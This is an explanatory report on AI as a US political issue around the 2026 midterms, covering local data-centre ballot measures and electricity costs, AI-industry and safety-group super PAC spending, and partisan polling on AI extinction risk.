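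Preemption could force an earlier choice. Democrats will control both houses in January 2027, but they will still need Trump's signature and, for most bills, Republican votes in the Senate. Thierer has said there will be no compromise unless Cantwell accepts preemption of state rules on frontier models. Trahan was willing to trade some state laws for a national one in her FRONTIER Act, but Beyer and Jacobs disliked the bill for that reason, and Cantwell left preemption out of her framework.

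## Local opposition to data centres

Many Americans first encounter AI as a local issue through data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store and process data. The largest ones train and run AI models. Anyone can go to a council meeting and object to a noisy data centre nearby without the technical knowledge, which few voters have, to judge whether a frontier model needs more testing.

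### Jobs, taxes, water and noise

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and in 2024 its legislature's research commission published a study of them, *Data Centers in Virginia*. Building a data centre employs about 1,500 people at the busiest stage. Once open, a typical 250,000-square-foot centre has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. The state's sales tax exemption for the industry cost $928 million in a single year.

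Local governments can still benefit financially from data centres, which pay property tax on expensive equipment and, unlike new houses, don't add pupils to local schools. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they provide more than a third of the general budget.

Residents' complaints include data centres' demand for water and electricity, their land use, and noise from their cooling systems and generators (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The Virginia commission found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

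### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. A single campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). It would use more electricity than all the homes in Wisconsin if it ran at full power all year.

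Whether a data centre raises other people's electricity bills depends largely on how much new equipment the grid needs. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the lines. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing lines can serve it, the same $100 million is spread over more sales and the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on lines, the charge rises to 12 cents, and households pay it too unless regulators make the data centre pay the difference.

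The industry's defenders can cite a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. Storms, wildfires, fuel prices and the replacement of old equipment explained much of the increase in other states.

Critics point to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year that began in June 2025, and the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to existing and expected data centres. The data centres' share comes to about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

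These findings are consistent, because growth in demand became expensive only where the grid ran out of spare capacity. The Virginia commission likewise found that data centres were paying their share of costs at the time, but that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a University of Houston poll in which 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electric bill. About 80 percent of Americans who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their bill had gone up. Many of those increases had other causes, such as the price of transformers, but data centres are easier to blame.

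### Wilmington and Monterey Park

Wilmington is a small city in Clinton County, Ohio, where Trump won about three-quarters of the vote in 2020. It has more reason than most places to want investment, because it lost thousands of jobs when the shipping company DHL closed its air hub there in 2008 and 2009. In February 2026 the city council approved four rezonings, covering about 546 acres, for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four on the November ballot. Lundry writes that the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings.

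Monterey Park, California, is a city of 60,000 people in Los Angeles County, which Kamala Harris won easily in 2024. The city itself put a permanent ban on data centres on the June ballot (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Voters approved it by 86 percent to 14, stopping at least one project that was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

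Voters in Wilmington and Monterey Park reached almost the same verdict, but only Wilmington's had to overrule their council.

A local refusal does not always stop a data centre. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a rezoning for one. The developer sued, and the township settled and let the project proceed. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) describes a rally that the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed held in front of the site after OpenAI and Oracle had broken ground there.

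Opponents elsewhere are similarly varied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026) profiled two full-time mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, for whom data centres were the main issue of the election. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years before the midterms. In South Memphis, for example, they objected to gas turbines powering xAI's computers near a historically Black neighbourhood.

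### Who wants data centres built

Few ordinary voters are keen on data centres. In an August 2026 survey, 20 percent of Americans thought building more of them was good for the country and 51 percent thought it was bad, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). The supporters are developers, AI companies, people with land to sell, construction unions, and officials who need revenue.

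Councils have a particular reason to approve data centres, because the host town collects the property tax while any increase in electricity costs falls on a whole region. A town that refuses one may therefore pay more for electricity because of a neighbour's data centre and receive none of the tax. This may help explain why officials and voters so often disagreed. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that by September 2026, citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 data centre measures scheduled for the year, and local governments had referred only seven.

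Above the local level, data centres have support in both parties. Trump backed the Port Washington project, according to *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a bill that would have paused construction until November 2027, MultiState reported. Andrew Mamo, the adviser to Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek panel that parts of the country wanted economic development and that a national ban was a bad idea.

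### The November ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres on November 3 and chose the stricter side in 40 of them, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses.

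Other counts differ slightly. Lundry, who runs a tracker of the results, counted 47 measures, of which the stricter side won 46. At least part of the difference comes from Maine, where he counted seven pauses and Ballotpedia counted four measures of any kind. Some articles say eight states because they were published before the final measures qualified.

The table gives results from Lundry for several places, along with the candidate who won the surrounding county in the 2024 presidential election.

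| Place | County's choice in 2024 | Question | Vote for the stricter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | Trump | Restrict data centres | 88% |
| Alhambra, California | Harris | Lock in the city's ban | 83%, with ballots still to count |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Trump | Overturn four rezonings | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | Trump | Throw out a deal for two data centres and a gas plant | About 80% |
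| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Trump | Adopt zoning, the only way to get a say over a planned data centre | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Trump | Require an independent review and hearing for large industrial projects | About 25% |

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said after the election that Democrats and Republicans had voted similarly in the places that restricted data centres, Mills reported. The results support this, at least for places where a data centre was a real possibility.

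The type of question on the ballot mattered more. The stricter side won an average of 81 percent in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all, and 79 percent in votes on a specific project. It won only 51 percent in votes on general rules that never mentioned data centres, such as zoning or a public vote on large developments. Harwood's measure was one of these. Many people who will vote against a data centre are much less sure about procedural rules, which make up most proposals to regulate AI.

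The near-unanimous result also exaggerates national opposition. People rarely organise a petition in a town where most residents are indifferent, so the places that voted were more hostile to data centres than average. The 47 measures drew about 260,000 votes, a tiny fraction of the national electorate. Three more local votes, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due in December.

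### How far the parties agree

National polls avoid that problem, and they show that majorities in both parties oppose a data centre nearby, though Democrats are much more likely to oppose one. In the CBS News exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed one in their community, according to Lundry. The 25-point gap between the parties is slightly larger than the gap on whether AI is developing too fast.

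Agreement looks weaker still when people can decline to take a side. A CNBC poll in October asked about a data centre within ten miles of home. Eighty percent of Democrats opposed it and 4 percent supported it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Trump promoted data centres, but 40 percent of supporters of his MAGA movement opposed having one nearby, while 29 percent supported it and the rest did neither.

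Opposition also grows when data centres are proposed closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 percent to 40 on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in their own state and 65 percent in their own town. Some people, though, oppose new data centres wherever they are built. In an October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new ones anywhere in the country, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

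How much voters care is harder to measure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll on Election Day, 42 percent of registered voters called limits on construction very important or their most important issue. In a late October survey by TrueDot.ai, only 3 percent named data centres as the most important issue in their vote. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in a low number, but the survey included an experiment that helps explain why such figures vary.

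TrueDot randomly split the 1,952 registered voters it polled into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported any influence. Asking "how much" from the start made it easy to report some influence, so polls probably overstate an issue's effect when they ask only how important it was.

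Voters may be starting to trust Democrats more than Republicans on data centres. A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), although the party did well almost everywhere that year.

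Early signs suggest that Republican politicians are becoming more sceptical of data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas grew more sceptical as the election approached, but still lost. If Republicans were reacting as they did to Al Gore on climate change, their politicians would instead become more enthusiastic about data centres, and their voters would follow.

### From a building to a rule

Many people who oppose data centres have no interest in rules for frontier models. The MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll were more likely to oppose a nearby data centre than to support one, but 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27 percent wanted a pause. In July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found that most voters did not want a data centre near them but also did not want Congress to get involved.

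In *The United States midterms come for AI*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes opposition to data centres from hostility to AI. Someone might oppose a data centre because they fear for a local river, and oppose AI because they fear for their job. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 percent named electricity bills, 15 percent strain on the grid, 15 percent harms from AI, and 13 percent water.

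There is some evidence that opposition to data centres is connected to distrust of AI. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, participants described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix didn't help much. But this suggests that distrust of AI makes people dislike data centres, not that local disputes over data centres make people want AI rules. Testing the second possibility would require surveying the same residents before and after a data centre was proposed in their town.

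Humans First and the sponsors of the national moratorium bill are trying to make the connection. A long halt to construction could slow frontier AI, because training the largest models takes a lot of computing power. But it would leave existing data centres running, and Alexander sees little support for closing them.

The companies may also be able to settle the local dispute without accepting any tests or limits on their models. A developer that pays for its own power plants, uses little water and builds far from houses would address most of voters' complaints.

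## How the AI industry and its critics spend on politics

AI's best-funded defenders are the companies that build it and their investors. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). But some of that money came from people who wanted stricter rules. Neither side told voters much about AI. The two largest networks' advertisements mostly avoided the subject, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026).

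The $79 million doesn't include a lot of political giving by people in the industry. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, gave more than $400 million and was by far the biggest donor of the midterms.

### Why money can matter when a cause is unpopular

Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC and a lower court's ruling soon afterwards. A super PAC can't give money to a candidate, so it pays for its own advertisements. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits, often called "dark money" groups, don't have to name their donors, so when one gives to a super PAC, the public may learn only the nonprofit's name.

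Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the midterms to groups that support or oppose AI regulation. The center wants stricter limits on such spending. Its total includes Anthropic's donations in support of regulation, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent against regulation.

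Few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, so a super PAC may gain more by frightening legislators than by persuading the public. Suppose 100 legislators are thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and a super PAC has $50 million. Spread evenly, that is $500,000 for each race, which might not worry many of them. If the super PAC instead spends $10 million to defeat one sponsor, the other 99 know it can afford to do this four more times, and none of them knows who will be next. Some may drop the bill even though their voters like it. The threat works only while legislators believe the money can beat them.

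The industry's political advertisements don't have to defend AI. Fortune (2026) reported that before the Illinois primaries in March 2026, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised voters that the candidates they backed would fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally referred to their own industries.

AI investors copied this approach from cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and took credit when he lost. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points. But the next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar), with votes from both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and that he won.

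### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two political strategists run it: Zac Moffatt, who has worked for Republicans, and Josh Vlasto, who worked for Democrats and then for Fairshake. FEC filings list Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, among the largest donors, with $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

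The group wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. It also set out to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future spends through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the group had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by October. The group said any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. Having allies in both parties also protects the industry when control of Congress changes, as it did in November.

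In April 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Announced totals can include promises that donors don't keep. Brockman, for example, planned to give a second $25 million but changed his mind, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

Leading the Future spent much less in the general election than its opponents had feared. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into those races and still held $34 million in cash. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records and independent race ratings that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised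 data centres and feared for their jobs.

The filings leave some of Leading the Future's spending unclear. The group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis in The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

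### Public First and its allies

A few months after Leading the Future started, two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First has a similar structure, with one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), another for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a related nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit opposes federal efforts to block state AI regulation unless adequate national safeguards replace it.

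Much of the money comes from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action in February 2026 and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not use the company's money on elections, Sledge reported. That limits Anthropic's role less than it seems to, because a donation that covers the group's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns. In the spring quarter Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If a filing lists only the nonprofit, voters can't see who originally gave that money. Public First therefore relies on the same disclosure gap that campaign finance reformers criticise elsewhere.

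Several smaller groups also want stricter rules. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with support from technology workers, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit. Tomorrow Together backs Democrats. You Can Push Back gets its money from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, but focuses on AI regulation. In all, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October, Curi reported. They had raised far less than the industry, but the gap in spending was smaller because Leading the Future had left so much of its money unspent.

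These groups do not always want the same candidates to win. Guardrails has opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was an author of the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2025 he entered the race for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target the following month.

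Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left the company because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among Leading the Future's backers, so the group was not opposing Bores because he had worked there. But Manhattan Democrats were more likely to turn against a candidate over immigration enforcement than over an AI safety law.

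Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge calculates a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks in this race, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. Other groups' spending brought outside money in the race to more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

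Bores finished second on June 23. The winner, Micah Lasher, got 39 percent of the vote without major spending by either AI network. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", Fortune reported.

Bores, whom Leading the Future targeted, lost, but his defeat is weak evidence of the group's power. Its opponents outspent it by nearly two to one, and the voters who rejected Bores mostly had other Democrats to choose from, so the result does not show that they disliked his views on AI. Legislators elsewhere could conclude that sponsoring an AI bill might bring $8 million in attacks, but also that it might bring even more money in support. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

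### Darline Graham and the South Carolina Senate seat

The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Some of the money helped her through a primary runoff. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower total of nearly $4.1 million.

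Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. Andrews used the source of the money supporting her opponent as an argument against that candidate. Even when a super PAC runs advertisements about other subjects, an opponent can still tell voters who paid for them.

A national swing towards Democrats could have defeated Graham, so her loss does not prove that AI money did. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas that year, and in Kansas AI groups spent only $81,000 on the losing Republican. Comparing Graham's vote with that of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot would better show how much the nickname hurt her.

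### Wins, losses and influence

The table covers seven competitive races, using figures from Sataua and White. A group "won" if the candidate it supported took the seat or a candidate it opposed lost.

| Race | Network | What it spent | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, with Building the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
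| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
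| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

Leading the Future won one race in four, and Public First won two. Six of the seven candidates they supported were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Buckhout and Marques won their primaries with the networks' support but lost in November, so a count of primaries alone would record both as successes. Counts also differ on which races were competitive. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* describes South Carolina as the only competitive race in which Leading the Future took part (Hashim, 2026).

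The networks had much better records before November. When an article appeared on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were in primaries not yet decided. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Because the two groups wanted opposite policies, their records can't show that voters preferred each group's policy. They mostly show that both groups were good at picking likely winners.

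White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and gives an example from crypto. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, where its money might have changed the result. Its overall success rate was about 91 percent, but about half of its $154.5 million went to races that its side lost.

White, in *Election results*, found the same difference in primaries where AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money was spent on the winning side. They spent small sums on many easy races and large sums on a few hard ones, some of which they lost.

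Groups that favour regulation can benefit from the same effect. Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent money on, as Hiscott and Hendrycks noted, but it supported Democrats in an extraordinarily good year for them.

The money may have had influence despite the defeats. A member of Congress in a safe seat may still feel grateful for $200,000, or worry that it will go to a primary challenger next time. That influence would show up in the bills legislators sponsor and the votes they cast rather than in election results.

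### Divisions among companies and a softer tone

AI companies disagree on regulation. Molly White told WYSU that the contest between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic supported the AI transparency law that California passed in 2025, while Andreessen Horowitz has fought state laws. Meta has its own super PACs, which focus on state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that groups on both sides were spending on state races by August because legislatures were writing most of the rules companies would have to follow.

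Some employees also disagree with their executives. OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, but Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at the company, gave to the safety side.

The industry's opposition to regulation softened in the autumn, around the time technology executives were calling for a slowdown. Stan reported that in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expected companies to moderate their opposition further because they did not want to upset the new Congress and had to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. He also thought legislators would fear the industry's super PACs less after the election.

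That change may be mostly tactical. Leading the Future still wanted a national standard to replace state laws, and a company can support federal regulation while lobbying for a weak version of it. Even a group that hadn't changed its views had reason to hold back money from general election races, because South Carolina had shown what an opponent could do with a large donation. The companies' positions on particular bills will be more informative than their statements about regulation in general.

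### Who pays for AI safety advocacy?

The industry's allies say that its critics are a network funded by effective altruists rather than a popular movement. David Sacks made this accusation against Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and others repeated it about Humans First. In September 2026, Trump's allies renewed the attack on Anthropic and on safety advocates with ties to effective altruism.

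The argument has a factual basis. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety groups for years and has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. If a few connected donors pay for research institutes, advocacy groups and super PACs, a politician who hears the same warning from all three may mistake it for three independent opinions. Critics add that Anthropic could profit from rules its competitors find harder to meet. After the midterms, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a broader version of the complaint in *2028*, criticising people who would leave control of AI to "a self-appointed elite" (Lehane, 2026).

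Donors on the safety side reply that the industry spent first and that they are trying to stop it from silencing politicians. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began giving after seeing how much money Leading the Future had raised. He did not want AI companies to influence candidates as crypto companies had in 2024. He has given to both parties, and other donors said party and specific policies were not their main motives.

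Neither account explains all the money. Effective altruists are a major source of it, but Guardrails also relies on technology workers, and some donors are employees who could lose money if regulation slowed their companies. The groups also disagree over candidates, which makes central direction less likely, though a well-organised network might divide its work by party, as both large networks do. Knowing where the money comes from does little to help voters judge whether the warnings are true. Most Americans already wanted more regulation before these super PACs existed.

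The accusation also applies to both sides in that neither network depends on small donors. Three gifts of $25 million provided most of the money Leading the Future had at its launch or received soon after, and its donors would profit directly from lighter rules.

### Plans for 2028

Lehane expects AI to be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election. He wants candidates to offer a "third path" between letting AI advance without limits and restricting control of it to a few people. He wants them to explain first how they would keep AI safe and people in control. This sounds more like the safety movement than like Leading the Future, which campaigns against state rules.

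Lehane supports his case with his own polling, in which 66 percent of voters wanted AI development to continue and 24 percent wanted a pause. But 53 percent wanted it to continue with stronger safeguards, and only 13 percent wanted it to continue without them. He also hopes that people who use AI regularly will come to trust it more. That may not reduce support for regulation, since frequent users in Navigator Research's poll were almost as likely as everyone else to want more of it.

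Public First is trying to increase support among conservatives, who will help choose the next Republican nominee. Its nonprofit announced a $15 million project for this in July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The money could matter more in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, where candidates already compete to criticise the industry.

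Guardrails wants AI itself to be a campaign issue. Before the midterms, it ran advertisements in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, wanted the elections to show whether candidates who took industry money would lose, and whether people would understand that the money was a central reason. Many of those candidates lost, but the national swing makes it hard to establish why.

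Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the midterms, less than any one of its three largest donors had given. It will need to persuade its donors that the first campaign was worth the money before it can threaten legislators across the country again.

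## Whether fear of extinction from AI can unite the parties

Most Harris voters and most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 63 percent saw that much risk, as did 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The two groups differed more on whether to pause development, which 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters wanted.

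### The case for a common cause

Most AI rules help some people at others' expense. A law against biased hiring software protects applicants and costs employers money, and each party can side with one group. An AI that escaped human control and killed everyone would benefit nobody. Some safety advocates therefore hope that existential risk can stay a nonpartisan issue.

Voters trust the two parties about equally on AI. Extinction from AI is also a new subject in politics, and few politicians have a record on it to defend. A bill about losing control of AI avoids at least one of the four partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified, because its definition of the problem has no party history.

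Some surveys support this view. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination, which the parties were already arguing about. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers reported in July 2026 that 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans thought AI posed a risk to society.

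Fear of extinction may divide voters less than some everyday worries do. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. That 18-point gap is wider than the 10-point gap on extinction in the Politico poll.

The parties' agreement to protect the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican who generally disliked regulation, supported it. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, and most consumers barely noticed the change. AI companies have no substitute to sell if the government stops them from building more powerful models.

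### Old disputes over new remedies

Legislators vote on remedies, and the usual remedies for existential risk resemble policies the parties already dispute. Licensing would make companies ask the government's permission to build a model. Mandatory testing would let officials delay a product. A pause could slow economic growth and help China, and a treaty would require trust in foreign governments.

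In a May poll, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act alone. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose acting alone.

| Remedy | Older dispute | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal government regulation (state legislators, 2021–22) | Size of government | 67% | 38% | +29 |
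| International coordination (voters, May 2026) | National independence | About 60% | About 40% | About +20 |
| Pause in development (Harris and Trump voters, September 2026) | Growth and competition with China | 58% | 44% | +14 |

All three gaps are wider than the one on the danger itself. But some remedies are so popular that most voters in both parties must support them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and accounted for all of the 14 percent who did not express support, 53 percent of Republicans would still have been in favour.

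Disliking a remedy can also change what people believe about the danger. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. Among Republicans shown a scientific prediction about global warming, 22 percent accepted it when the proposed response was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation. In another experiment, people with liberal views on guns were less willing to see burglary as a serious problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

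If AI works the same way, Republicans who now fear extinction might fear it less once they associate that fear with a new federal agency. Democrats might do the same if the proposed remedy were, for example, military control of the leading laboratories.

The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is a closer precedent than the ozone layer. Nuclear war also threatened everyone, and about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze on American and Soviet weapons. Reagan argued a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. When the House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, most Democrats voted for it and most Republicans voted against it. Four years later Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The Senate approved it 93 to 5, with most Republicans supporting arms control that their own president had negotiated.

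The advocates may also put off some conservatives. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has funded much of the work on AI safety, has been a major donor to Democrats, and Anthropic has hired several officials from the Biden administration. These ties are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but voters who cannot judge the technical arguments may reasonably consider who is making them. But the movement also has Republican allies, including Steve Bannon and Chris Stewart, the former congressman who helped found the Public First super PAC network.

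### Fear of extinction has changed sides

In 2023 Republicans were more worried than Democrats that AI could threaten humanity. In a Monmouth University poll that January, 55 percent of Americans worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence, and Republicans were more likely to say so. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61 percent agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, including 70 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 and 60 percent of Biden voters. Evangelical Christians were more likely than others to agree strongly.

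Other polls that year found smaller differences. One for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. In an April poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov (2023) found that 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

YouGov has since repeated that question. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

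| Date | View | Democratic or liberal side | Republican or conservative side | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 60% of Biden voters | 70% of Trump voters | −10 |
| Summer 2023 | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans | −3 |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
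| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | +9 |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | +10 |
| 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | +17 |

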